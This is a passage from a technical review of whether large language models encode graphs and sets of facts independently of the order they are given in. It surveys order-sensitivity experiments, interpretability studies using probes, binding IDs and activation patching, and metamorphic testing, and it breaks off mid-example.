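A drop in accuracy on shuffled input is evidence against the stronger claim if the errors occur when the model builds the representation rather than when it uses it. The drop is not evidence against the weaker claim. Hoyle and colleagues asked for a "robust" encoding, which is close to the stronger claim. That is the claim that matters for a system that receives facts from a database in no particular order. The weaker claim is enough for someone who wants to know whether transformers can encode a graph at all.

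Taken literally, the stronger claim is too demanding, since a single mistake on a single order would refute it. People who understand arithmetic make mistakes in long sums, and make more when the numbers are badly arranged. How often a model fails and why matter more than any single mistake. GPT-4-turbo's results on rules look like mistakes of this kind, because a small error rate at each step is enough to explain them. G1's results on bipartite matching don't fit this explanation, because its accuracy fell from 85.0% to 7.9% when the edges were shuffled, and also dropped when the nodes were renumbered, even though renumbering added no work. These drops would be expected if the model had learned patterns specific to its training format instead of the structure of the graph.

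## How much current large models still depend on order

Many of the largest effects of order were found in models that are small or several generations old, such as GPT-3.5 in Ge and colleagues' experiments and the one-billion-parameter Llama that Vajda trained on plain text. The larger gpt-oss model that Herbst and colleagues tested was less sensitive to order on most tasks. A recent test of six commercial models found no measurable effect.

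### Six models and two orders

Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, gave six models 125 questions, each with 50 triples from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Some of the triples were on the path to the answer, and the others were about nearby entities. The benchmark LC-QuAD 2.0 supplied 82 questions that take one or two steps through Wikidata's graph, and another benchmark, QALD-10, supplied 43 that take three or more. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash.

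Canedo defined five orders for the triples but compared only two in this experiment, one with the answer path first and one random. With two formats, six models and 125 questions, this gave 3,000 answers. Canedo scored them by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's words that belong to the correct answer with the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave.

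| Comparison of the two orders | Difference in F1 |
|---|---|
| Both formats, 50 triples | +0.006 |
| Prose format only | −0.003 |
| Follow-up, 50 triples | +0.009 |
| Follow-up, 200 triples | −0.005 |

The prose format is the cleanest comparison because it keeps the triples in the order given, whereas some other formats regroup them by subject. The follow-up, with another 3,000 answers, added unrelated triples to test whether order matters more in a longer list. This was a harder test because the relevant triples are further apart. The answer path makes up 23 of the 50 triples on average, so nearly every second triple is relevant even in a random order, compared with only about one in nine in a list of 200.

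Canedo gives no margin of error for these differences. Other comparisons on the same questions have 95% intervals of roughly ±0.01 to ±0.025, so this experiment could easily have missed an effect of 0.01 or 0.02. It would have detected a drop anywhere near as large as those that earlier studies found in smaller models.

### What the models could do without the structure

A result like this is evidence of a structured representation only if models without one would probably have done worse, and there are several reasons to doubt that they would have.

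The models had probably learned many of the facts in training, since they scored 0.299 overall and 0.427 on QALD-10 when Canedo supplied no triples and let them answer from memory. With the triples, they scored only 0.270 on QALD-10, but that prompt told them to use only the facts provided, and the prompt without triples did not. Canedo therefore retracted an initial conclusion that the graph made the models worse on harder questions. When both prompts included the instruction, the triples raised F1 from 0.044 to 0.311 on three-step questions. The gain on four-step questions was smaller and, with only 12 questions, inconclusive.

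The instruction seems to have kept the models from answering from memory alone, since they scored just 0.035 when given the instruction but no triples. But memory can still help when the triples are present. A model that has memorized the answer only has to find that name in the list, which it can do whatever order the triples are in and without following the path.

One could test for this by keeping all the names and scrambling the connections. Canedo instead replaced all the triples with another question's, which lowered F1 to 0.005 but removed the names along with the connections. One could also look only at the 48 questions that the models could not answer at all from memory. Canedo used those questions to check whether irrelevant triples do harm, but did not report how order affected performance on them.

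Many of the questions also could not have revealed an effect of order. The triples contained the complete answer for 76 of the 82 questions from LC-QuAD 2.0 but only 16 of the 43 from QALD-10. One question asks where the poet Alexander Pope is buried, but the program that collected its triples picked the wrong Alexander. The triples are about Alexander von Humboldt, Jenson Button and Alex Salmond, so no order of them leads to the answer. At the other extreme, 46 questions take a single step, so a model can copy a name from one triple and ignore how the others fit together.

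Of the 125 questions, 46 take more than one step and have their complete answer in the triples. If order changed F1 by 0.03 on those 46 and had no effect on the rest, the overall difference would be only 0.011.

### Answers that change while the average stays the same

Canedo compares average scores and does not report how often a model gave the same answer to the same question in both orders. Averages are a poor measure of this. Suppose for simplicity that every answer is either right or wrong, and that 58% are right in each order, which is close to the models' overall score with the correct triples. The same 58% of questions might be answered correctly both times, in which case order made no difference to correctness. But it is also possible that only 16% are answered correctly both times, 42% only in the first order and 42% only in the second. Correctness would then depend on order for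 84% of the questions, even though the average is the same in both orders.

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured agreement question by question, using invented facts that no model could have memorized. A program puts between 4 and 1,024 people in a line and describes it by comparing neighbours, for example "James is in front of Andrew". It then shuffles these statements and adds a question about whether the person at one end of the line is in front of the person at the other. For two of the models, Jiang and Zhai changed only the order of the statements. They also sent the original prompt a second time, because the models' output is partly random and an answer may change even when the input stays the same.

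| Result, in per cent | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, original order | 93.1 | 94.1 |
| Correct, new order | 93.2 | 93.6 |
| Same answer in both orders | 92.6 | 91.1 |
| Same answer when the prompt is repeated unchanged | 96.4 | 93.7 |

Reordering the input changes a small share of the models' answers, even though their average accuracy stays almost the same. GPT-4.1 was slightly more accurate with the new order, but 7.4% of its answers changed, compared with 3.6% when it received the same prompt twice. Reordering therefore changed about 4 more answers in every 100 for GPT-4.1, and about 3 more for GPT-5.

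A correct answer also does not show that the model put the whole line together, because the question is always about the two ends and one statement is enough to answer it. If Heather is at one end and in front of anybody, she must be at the front. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge this shortcut.

Changing the wording lowered accuracy more than changing the order did. When Jiang and Zhai reversed every statement, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" became "Bob is behind Amy", and also reshuffled the statements, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell to 84.1% and GPT-5's to 82.9%. The facts were the same, so a model can be nearly insensitive to order and still depend on how each fact is worded.

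An accident in an earlier version of the test showed that models readily use order when it reveals information about the answer. Each prompt includes a list of everyone's names, and the program originally wrote this list in the order the people were standing. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with no special training on the task, was right 90.5% of the time with that list and 77.3% with a shuffled one. A smaller Qwen model trained on the faulty prompts fell from 100% to 62.3% when the list was shuffled.

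### When a model writes before it answers

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which creates a further problem for the test. Take the shuffled edge list from the previous section:

```
(4, 5) (1, 6) (3, 4) (1, 2) (6, 5) (2, 4) (1, 3)
```

A model might begin its reasoning by writing the edges down again, grouped by starting node:

```
1: 2, 3, 6
2: 4
3: 4
4: 5
6: 5
```

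From then on it can work from its own list. Let c(x) be the text that a model writes after reading the input x, and let h be whatever it does to get from that text to an answer, so that

f(x) = h(c(x))

If the model writes the same sorted list for every order of the edges, then c(l(g)) = c(l′(g)), and the final answer is the same too. This holds for any h, even one that would fail badly on a shuffled list. The model passes the order test because it wrote the edges in a standard order, so the test no longer shows whether the model also represents the structure internally.

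To sort the edges, a model has to read each one correctly, including its direction, but it doesn't need an internal state that holds the whole graph. It can write the list one line at a time, looking for every edge that starts with 1, then every edge that starts with 2, and so on. For someone who only wants reliable answers, it makes no difference whether the structure is inside the model or in the list it writes, but it matters for Hoyle and colleagues' criterion, which concerns what is inside the model.

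According to *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025), models that learn to reason through reinforcement learning often start to repeat parts of the user's request. Even an exact copy helps, because in a model that processes text from left to right, every token of the second copy can draw on the whole of the first. When the researchers repeated the entire prompt, models that answered without reasoning did better in 47 of 70 tests and worse in none. With reasoning switched on, repetition made little or no difference, which is consistent with reasoning already providing much of the same benefit.

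This also affects how to read Canedo's result. The prompt asked for the answer before the supporting triples, so writing out the triples could not have helped a model find the answer. But the two GPT-5 models reasoned before they wrote anything visible. Canedo reports the effect of order only as an average over all six models, so it is unclear whether the models that answered directly were equally steady across orders.

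### Shuffling the reasoning itself

In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected reasoning that three models had written for problems in mathematics, science and programming. They shuffled the lines of the reasoning and gave it back to the model that wrote it, which had to answer immediately. The table shows percentage accuracy with the original and shuffled reasoning.

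| Model | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 78.0 → 78.0 | 58.1 → 55.6 | 55.9 → 46.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 91.3 → 90.9 | 71.2 → 71.2 | 50.3 → 43.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.7 → 89.7 | 78.8 → 78.8 | 63.5 → 61.0 |

According to the paper's abstract, shuffling lines lowers scores by less than half a percentage point. Most of the results in mathematics and science fit that figure, but in programming the models lost between 2 and 10 points.

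The reasoning usually states the answer somewhere, often several times, so a model may only need to find it. The researchers tested this with gpt-oss-120b on the mathematics problems by replacing parts of the reasoning with a blank symbol:

| What they hid | Original order | Shuffled lines | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.3 | 90.9 | −0.4 |
| All letters | 96.0 | 90.6 | −5.4 |
| The correct answer | 73.3 | 71.3 | −2.0 |
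| All letters and the correct answer | 68.1 | 51.8 | −16.3 |

With the answer hidden, the model was right less often, but order still made little difference as long as the words remained. Order mattered much more when the model had to work out the answer from numbers and symbols alone.

Chen, Liao and colleagues conclude that models may treat their reasoning as something close to an unordered set of constraints. Their evidence only addresses whether a model can take an answer from notes it has already made. The problems stayed in their original order, so the experiment does not show that the models could have written equally good notes from a shuffled problem.

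### The same models with and without reasoning

If written reasoning compensates for an inconvenient order, switching it off should make the model less consistent. Jiang and Zhai tested this on GPT-5.4 with lines of up to 1,024 people. They reshuffled the statements in the second version of each prompt but also turned some of them around, so the results do not isolate the effect of order.

| Reasoning | Correct, first version | Correct, second version | Same answer to both |
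|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 82.6 | 79.2 |
| Low | 97.7 | 96.9 | 96.0 |
| Medium | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| High | 99.9 | 99.4 | 99.4 |

Without reasoning, the model gave the same answer to both versions 79.2% of the time, compared with 90.3% when it received the same prompt twice. With medium reasoning, the two figures were almost equal, at 98.4% and 98.8%.

However, as with G1 on renumbered graphs, high accuracy alone explains nearly all of this agreement. With medium reasoning, the model made so few errors that its two answers could differ at most 1.8% of the time.

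The difference between the versions remained in the length of the reasoning. At the high setting, GPT-5.4 averaged 2,052 reasoning tokens for the first version and 3,455 for the second. Qwen3.5-27B showed the same kind of difference with a limit of 24,000 tokens. Almost all the answers it finished were correct, but it reached the limit more often on the second version, and its accuracy over all prompts was 87.0% for the first and 79.1% for the second. Reasoning length can therefore show extra work that is not visible in the final answers.

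Reasoning did not always restore consistency. For lines of 2,048 people, GPT-5.4 at the high setting was right 94.0% of the time on the first version and 65.0% on the second, although it never ran out of space. Length may not be the only reason for the gap, because the statements that Jiang and Zhai reversed all described one end of the line in the shorter problems but were scattered along it in the longer ones.

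Other studies find that reasoning reduces the effect of order without removing it. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) reports that the order of the clauses significantly affected accuracy on every type of logic problem tested. Shuffling the clauses improved accuracy on one type, apparently because neighbouring clauses had suggested a misleading pattern. *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares two versions of a model that reads images and text, one with reasoning and one without, and varies whether the images or the text come first. On one benchmark, the gap between the two orders was 19.0 points without reasoning and 7.2 points with it. On another, the gap narrowed only from 6.1 to 5.0 points.

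### Tests of the newest models

As of early December 2026, no published test seems to have given GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4 the same graph or set of facts in different orders. The newest commercial model with question-by-question results is GPT-5.4, but those results don't separate the effect of order from that of wording. The best question-by-question evidence on order alone in commercial models is for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

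The evidence has a similar gap for large graphs. *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (Porras-Valenzuela, Arora and Ribeiro, 2026) tested models on graphs with up to 2,000 nodes, but changed the order only on the much smaller graphs of the Erdős benchmark. On those graphs, renumbering the nodes and shuffling the edges at the same time lowered the score of G1's 7-billion-parameter version by 15 points.

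Newer models still get many questions about graphs wrong, so a different input order could still change a large share of their results. In one setting of *GraphNIAH* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long real-world graphs, Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 77% overall and GPT-5.6 Luna scores 40%.

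## What measurements inside the model add

In an order test, researchers infer a model's internal state from its answers. With open models, whose parameters anyone can download, they can also examine that state directly. They have found internal records of who stands in which relation to whom, and editing such a record can change the model's answer in the expected way. But these records don't always fit the assumptions behind the test. Some contain the order of the text along with the facts, and a model can record a graph while making little use of it.

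### How researchers read and change a model's state

A transformer computes vectors, which are lists of numbers, for each token. A probe is a small program trained to predict a property, such as whether two nodes share an edge, from these vectors. An intervention changes a vector while the model is running to test whether the output changes as expected. Activation patching is an intervention that copies a vector from the model's run on one input into its run on another.

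A successful probe shows only that the information is present. The model may not use it, or the probe may be guessing from the words alone. Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) checked for such guessing in *LLMs Think with DAGs*. They trained probes to predict how the statements in a proof depend on one another, using the internal states of Qwen models that had read a set of facts and rules. Probes did much worse when trained on states from a model that had read a statement without the facts and rules, on a bag of words, or on randomly shuffled labels. None of these comparisons changes the order of the premises, so they don't show whether a probe could recover the structure as well if the premises were in a different order.

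### A state as a sum of fillers and roles

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose a formula for how a vector could encode structure. Each element, or filler, has a vector f, and each position it can occupy, or role, has a vector r. The state is then approximately

W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product, which multiplies every number in f by every number in r and arranges the results in a table. The formula adds the tables for all filler-role pairs. The learned matrix W and vector b then convert the sum into a vector of the size the model normally uses.

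Take the triple (Ned, fatherOf, Rod), and leave out the relation for simplicity. Let Ned be (1, 2), Rod (3, 1), the subject role (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1):

```
Ned as subject   Rod as object     Sum
    1  0             0  3          1  3
    2  0             0  1          2  1
```

The first column of the sum contains the vector for Ned and the second contains the vector for Rod. If Rod were the father of Ned, the columns would be swapped. Adding the two name vectors without roles gives (4, 3) in both cases, so the result is a bag of labels that doesn't record who is whose father.

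In the formula, the state is a sum, and a sum is the same in whatever order its parts are added, so the state depends on the order of the text only if the roles do. For example, "Ned is the father of Rod" and "Rod's father is Ned" produce different sums if the roles are "first name" and "second name", but the same sum if the roles are "father" and "child". Roles that stay the same when the word order changes would satisfy the first assumption behind Hoyle and colleagues' criterion, that the internal representation depends only on the graph.

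### Seven models and the state at the full stop

McCoy and colleagues tested the formula on seven language models, from GPT-2 XL (2019) to a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. They used the vector at the full stop, where a model reading left to right first has the whole sentence available. They trained a separate network to write out the sentence from this vector, then replaced the vector with the formula's approximation and checked whether the network still produced the right sentence.

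For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", it always did, in every model. But these sentences all have the same form, so the subject is always the second word and the result can't distinguish a grammatical role from a position. A harder set included passive sentences and sentences with relative clauses or several verbs. On this set, roles that gave each word's distance from both ends of the sentence worked substantially better than roles based on grammar, even when the network had to write out a grammatical analysis instead of the sentence.

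The full-stop vectors thus record the string well enough for a reader to work out its structure, but the roles in that record change when the word order does. The models may still contain some other record. The experiment covers only one token per sentence, and the network that read the vectors was not part of the language model.

McCoy and colleagues avoided both limitations in a further experiment with gpt-oss-20b. They gave the model six tasks, including arithmetic, logic and turning active sentences into passive ones. They replaced its states for the input tokens at every layer and let the model itself produce the answer. Roles designed for each task worked best. With these, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal. But on the language tasks, roles based on position did only slightly worse.

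### Moving an adjective from the object to the subject

If a state is such a sum, researchers can edit it by subtracting one filler-role pair and adding another. McCoy and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b sentences such as "The economists stopped the polite tourists" and asked it to put them in the present tense. They subtracted "polite" as an adjective of the object from the model's states and added it as an adjective of the subject. The model then responded as if the input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists".

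Such edits worked 98.0% of the time for adjectives, 95.8% for relative clauses and 89.2% for prepositional phrases. The average across 31 types of edit in all six tasks was 90.3%. Edits to roles worked much less often when the researchers changed only the moved word's own vectors, so the model seems to represent structure across the states of many tokens.

These edits could still work by changing a word's position rather than its grammatical role. To find out, McCoy and colleagues constructed pairs of edits that make the same move in the string but different moves in the structure:

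| Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|
| The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian. | The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian. |
| The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian. | The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian. |

In both rows, "popular" moves from the fifth position to the eighth. If only position matters, the edit for one sentence should also work on the other. The next table gives the range of success rates, in per cent, across two tasks (changing the tense and forming the passive).

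| Construction and direction | Edit made for this structure | Edit made for the other structure |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase, adjective moves later | 94–100 | 0 |
| Prepositional phrase, adjective moves earlier | 94–100 | 0–7 |
| Relative clause, adjective moves later | 98–100 | 0–38 |
| Relative clause, adjective moves earlier | 98–100 | 7–61 |

The effect of the edits depended almost entirely on structure in sentences with prepositional phrases. In sentences with relative clauses, the wrong edit in some cases worked more than half the time, so the roles the model represents there appear to depend on both grammar and position.

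In the passive task, the model read an active sentence and wrote a passive one, and the correct edits still worked at least 94% of the time. An edited role can therefore carry over to an output with a different word order. But the input was always active, whereas the order test changes the order of the input and keeps the facts the same. Even representing grammatical roles would not be enough for that test, because the spy is the helper in both "The spy helped the poet" and "The poet was helped by the spy" but the subject of only the first.

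### Binding a person to a country

If the input describes two families, a list of facts such as "Ned is a father" and "Rod is a child" doesn't show whether Ned is Rod's father. The model also has to bind the right names together. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) studies this with prompts that state, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. When asked which city Bob lives in, the model should answer "Bangkok".

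They propose that the model attaches a binding ID to every name and every country, and gives the same ID to those that belong together. For a name e and a country a in the k-th pair, the states are approximately

state of e = f(e) + b(k)

state of a = f′(a) + b′(k)

Here f and f′ encode the words, while b and b′ encode the ID. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose ID matches Bob's.

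Feng and Steinhardt tested this on the 30-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an early open model from Meta. They estimated the difference between the two IDs and used it to swap the countries' IDs, leaving everything else unchanged. Accuracy fell from 99% to 0% for the first person and from 100% to 3% for the second, as expected if the model now matched each person with the wrong country. Swapping the people's IDs had the same effect. When the researchers swapped both sets of IDs, the pairs matched again and accuracy returned to 97% and 99%. Using random vectors instead of the ID difference had almost no effect.

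The researchers also swapped the positions of people and, separately, of countries. These models use a token's position when attention compares it with another token, so the researchers could make attention treat Alice's state as if it were in Bob's position, and Bob's as if it were in Alice's. If the model had relied on position to match people with countries, its answers should have switched. The probabilities hardly changed when the researchers moved people, and changed slightly when they moved countries. Countries in later positions became somewhat more probable, whichever person they belonged to.

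Feng and Steinhardt moved states that the model had already computed and did not rewrite the text, so their result resembles order invariance inside the model but does not establish it. The IDs depend on the order of the text, because the first pair gets one ID and the second pair another. If Bob's sentence came first, Bob and Thailand would get the ID that Alice and France had before. The states would then differ from those for the original text, even though each person would still share an ID with the right country.

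Reordering the sentences in effect relabels the pairs. Hoyle and colleagues' assumption that r(l(g)) = r(l′(g)) would then be false, but the model could still give the same answers in both orders. A model can therefore pass the test with different states, as long as they encode the same connections and the model reads them in a way that ignores the arbitrary labels.

### Why longer lists cause trouble

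Two pairs are an easy case. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied lists of up to 20 groups in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They used activation patching on pairs of prompts like these:

| | Prompt that receives the state | Prompt that supplies the state |
|---|---|---|
| Who loves what | Ann ale, Joe jam, Pete pie, Tim tea | Joe ale, Ann pie, Pete jam, Tim tea |
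| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Correct answer | tea | pie |

The researchers copied the last token's state from the second prompt into the first, just before the model retrieves its answer. The model will then answer "jam" if the copied state contains "the second pair", "ale" if it contains "whatever goes with Ann", and "pie" if it contains a direct pointer to "pie".

All of these occurred. A group's place in the list controlled the answer when the group was near the beginning or end of 20 groups. In the middle, place accounted for only about 20% of the models' behaviour, and the models relied more on the other two kinds of information. Many of the other answers there came from nearby groups. A formula combining all three kinds of information predicted the next-word probabilities with 95% agreement.

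Moving a fact from the end of a list to the middle can therefore change how the model retrieves it and make retrieval less reliable, even if the model has bound the right words together. This may explain some failures in order tests, although Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not reorder the same facts and compare the answers.

### Graphs that a model learns from walks

Other experiments use whole graphs. The prompt contains a random walk, which starts at one node and repeatedly moves to a random neighbour. The walk "apple, lime, fig, lime, plum" shows edges between apple and lime, lime and fig, and lime and plum. Different walks that cross every edge are different linearizations of the same graph, though they repeat some edges.

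Park, Lee and colleagues introduced this task in 2025 to study in-context learning of representations. They arranged 16 unrelated words in a four-by-four grid and gave Llama-3.1-8B walks on it. As the walk grew longer, the model abruptly became much better at naming a valid neighbour. Its internal states for the words also came to resemble the grid when reduced to a few dimensions. The researchers interpreted this as evidence that the model infers the graph.

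Arditi replied in 2026 that the improvement could be explained by induction heads, which are parts of the attention mechanism that find earlier occurrences of the current word and copy what followed. A model that does this can predict valid neighbours without representing the whole grid.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, tried to decide between these explanations. In one experiment, the prompt mixed walks on the grid with walks on a ring of the same 16 words. When the mixture was equal, plots of the model's states showed the grid along some dimensions and the ring along others. The researchers argue that copying would have produced a single blend of the two. However, they judged the separation from the plots and did not measure how closely the dimensions match each graph, which they leave to future work.

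Their numerical measure also gives little support. It compares the distances between neighbouring nodes' states with the overall spread, so a lower value means a better match with the graph. For the ring, it rose from 0.785 in short prompts to 0.828 ± 0.076 in long ones, when it should have fallen if the model was building up the graph.

The patching experiment used 200 pairs of prompts. Each pair had one prompt from the grid and one from the ring, both ending with the same word. Kowalyshyn and colleagues copied the final token's state from one prompt into the other and measured how strongly the model then preferred the first graph's neighbours to the second's, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 a complete transfer.

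| Layer of the copied state | Transfer | Score for edges absent from the receiving prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.598 | −2.814 |
| 26 | 0.860 | 0.492 |
| 30 | 0.987 | 2.000 |

Layer 30 is close to the end of this 32-layer model, so the copied state probably contains much of the answer already. The last column is meant to rule out copying, because those edges never appeared in the receiving prompt, but they very probably appeared in the prompt that supplied the state. A walk of 1,400 words on the grid crosses each edge about 58 times on average (1,399/24). An induction head could have found the neighbours in that prompt, and patching would have transferred its result to the receiving prompt.

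The researchers also calculated the average difference between states from grid prompts and states from ring prompts, and added five times this difference to the states from new ring prompts. This produced 0.449 of the full effect. A random vector of the same length produced 0.019, and a vector calculated from shuffled labels produced −0.006. So something in the state distinguishes the two graphs and affects the output, but distinguishing them doesn't require representing every edge. Predictions for edges not shown in the prompt were much harder to shift. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and a representation of the graph probably work together.

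### Recording a graph without using it

Copying does not help when the question requires more than naming a neighbour. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) placed the names of fruits on a grid and gave the model a walk of 48 to 80 steps. They then gave it a few pairs of fruits in which the second was two steps to the right of the first, and the model had to complete another pair. According to Matsutani and colleagues, Lepori and colleagues found earlier in 2026 that open and commercial models fail at this task even when their internal states reflect the grid.

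Matsutani and colleagues put up to 32 solved examples before the question. Each example had its own walk and arrangement of the fruits, so the model could not copy the answer. Accuracy improved on all five kinds of grid in all three Qwen3 models for which they report the full comparison. They found improvements in other model families too.

The improvement might have come from a better record of the graph. To test this, the researchers trained a probe that assigns each fruit u a point z_u in a space of two dimensions (four for one of the grids) and calculates the probability that two fruits are neighbours:

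p(u, v) = σ(β − ‖z_u − z_v‖²)

The function σ converts any number into a probability, and β is a learned constant. With β = 1, the probability is about 68% for two fruits half a unit apart and about 5% for two fruits two units apart.

The probe recovered the neighbours far better than chance, and about equally well with any number of examples. The model had therefore recorded the graph from the start. Since one probe had to work for hundreds of walks with different arrangements, the model must record different walks in a similar form. This is closer to what the order test measures than any result from the patching experiments. Short walks can miss some edges, though, so the full graph can't be recovered from every walk.

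Matsutani and colleagues then removed the dimensions that the probe had used. Because other dimensions might still hold information about the graph, they repeatedly trained a new probe and removed the dimensions it used. As a control, they removed the same number of random dimensions. Relative to the control, removing the graph information did more damage when the prompt contained solved examples than when it did not. The examples seem to have made the model use a record of the graph that it already had. The control accounts for the damage caused by removing dimensions in general, but the removed dimensions might also have held other information that the task requires.

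The examples also changed which dimensions of the model's states encoded the graph. A probe that worked on prompts with examples failed on prompts without them, although a new probe could find the graph there too. The dimensions used when the prompt has examples may be easier for later layers to read.

### Whether attention rebuilds the graph

In *SLASH the Sink*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that language models "spontaneously reconstruct the graph's topology internally". They report that the attention between tokens shows this. In some middle layers, it formed a sawtooth pattern that matched a reference pattern they had calculated from the graph.

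The reference pattern marks two tokens as connected if they belong to edges with the same source node. Liu and colleagues also rearranged each edge list so that edges with the same source stood together. The diagrams below treat each edge as a unit and show which earlier edges the pattern marks, first for a grouped list and then for an ungrouped one:

```
         (0,1) (0,3) (2,3)             (0,1) (2,3) (0,3)
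(0,1)      1                  (0,1)      1
(0,3)      1     1            (2,3)      0     1
(2,3)      0     0     1      (0,3)      1     0     1
```

In the grouped list, the marks form solid blocks along the diagonal. An attention head that favours recent tokens would match much of this pattern without any information about the graph. In the ungrouped list, another edge lies between (0, 1) and (0, 3), so favouring recent tokens would no longer be enough to match the pattern.

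The reference pattern also doesn't depend on where the edges lead. The list (0, 2) (0, 1) (2, 1) describes a different graph from the grouped list above but has the same pattern. Even a perfect match would therefore show only that the model groups edges by source.

Liu and colleagues measured accuracy on ungrouped lists but did not check whether the sawtooth pattern followed the scattered edges. Attention to the beginning of the prompt is often very large, and their method spreads some of it across all the other tokens. The table shows percentage accuracy at deciding whether a graph contains a cycle.

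| Model and edge list | Normal attention | Adjusted attention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, grouped | 66.3 | 68.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ungrouped | 56.5 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, grouped | 38.0 | 89.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, ungrouped | 31.5 | 84.3 |

They take the gains on ungrouped lists as evidence that the attention heads they identified are fundamental to reasoning about structure. But they found those heads using grouped lists and obtained the gains by adjusting every head in the same layers. When they adjusted only the identified heads, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on this task fell from 39.5% to 14.3%. The method may well be useful, but these results don't show that attention rebuilds the graph.

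On questions about paths that visit every node, Qwen3-8B with adjusted attention scored 31.8% on both grouped and ungrouped lists, and Llama scored 31.8% and 32.0%. Scores this similar could mean that the models gave nearly the same answer to every question, in which case the answers would be stable but uninformative, as in the earlier problem.

For triples in the style of WebNLG, the internal evidence is weaker still. *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model 5,000 questions about films, each with a list of triples. The study measured how far attention concentrated on the triples that link the question to the answer, and how closely the model's state resembled the supporting triples. These measures' correlations with answering correctly were only 0.05 and 0.15 in absolute value, so each accounts for at most about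 2% of the variation. The analysis changed nothing inside the model, so even these weak links may not be causal.

### Four combinations of invariance and structure

A model's output may or may not be invariant, and the model may or may not have a structured representation. The evidence for the four combinations is uneven:

| Output invariant | Structured representation | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
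| Yes | Yes | LLaMA with two people and two countries, judged by its answers |
| Yes | No | Networks that sort letters; the Graph Transformer Language Model without edges |
| No | Yes | LLaMA with two people and two countries, judged by its exact probabilities |
| No | No | G1 on bipartite graphs, from its outputs only |

LLaMA appears twice because exchanging the countries' positions shifted its probabilities slightly but did not change its answers. It passes if the test compares answers, but fails if the probabilities must be equal, as in Hoyle and colleagues' formula. Both entries are provisional because the text itself stayed in one order.

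The clearest internal evidence for invariance without structure comes from small networks that McCoy and colleagues trained to put letters in alphabetical order. The correct output is the same for every order of the input, and the networks were right at least 97% of the time on average. A bag of letters, with no roles, approximated their internal states reasonably well. Networks that had to copy or reverse the letters needed roles, and a bag approximated their internal states poorly. The Graph Transformer Language Model without edges belongs in the same row as the alphabetizing networks, since it is invariant by design.

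When the prompt contains no solved examples, Matsutani and colleagues' models don't fit neatly into any row. They record the graph but hardly use it, and a representation counts as structured only if the output depends on it. The researchers also didn't compare the answers a model gives for different walks on the same graph. A model that doesn't use its record of the graph could give different answers for different walks, or the same wrong answer for all of them.

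The last combination is the hardest to confirm with measurements inside the model. Herbst and colleagues' results suggest that G1 belongs there, but they didn't examine its internal states. Even if a probe found no graph in those states, the graph could be present in dimensions that the probe doesn't read.

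## How to design a test whose result can be interpreted

Software engineers have a similar problem when they must check a program without knowing the right output. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, credits Chen, Cheung and Yiu with a solution from 1998, metamorphic testing. The tester changes an input in a known way and checks that the output changes, or stays the same, as it should. For example, a program that squares numbers must give the same result for 7 and −7, and the tester can check this without knowing what that result should be.

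Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write such a rule, called a metamorphic relation, as an implication:

R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂))

If the inputs satisfy R_in, the outputs must satisfy R_out. In the order test, inputs x₁ and x₂ satisfy R_in if they contain the same triples, and the outputs satisfy R_out if the answers are the same.

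Cho and colleagues collected 191 of these relations from earlier research. One, the shuffling rule, requires a model to give the same answer after the sentences of a text are reordered. Another, the swapping rule, applies when a model names the relation between two entities. If that relation is asymmetrical, swapping the entities should produce the opposite relation. GPT-4 and two other models of its generation broke the shuffling rule in 14% of cases and the swapping rule in 80%. Some of the swapping failures may be scoring errors, since a relation can have several correct names, but Cho and colleagues list the swapping rule among those with few false alarms.

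A metamorphic relation can hold even when the model's first answer is wrong, as happened in about 27% of the cases in one study. An order test should therefore use graphs for which a program can calculate the right answer.

### A task that needs the connections

The answer should depend on who is connected to whom. Here is a small example with invented people:

```
(Dalvo, supervises, Kerin)
(Kerin, supervises, Moba)
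(Tesk, supervises, Orlin)
(Orlin, supervises, Pavu)
```

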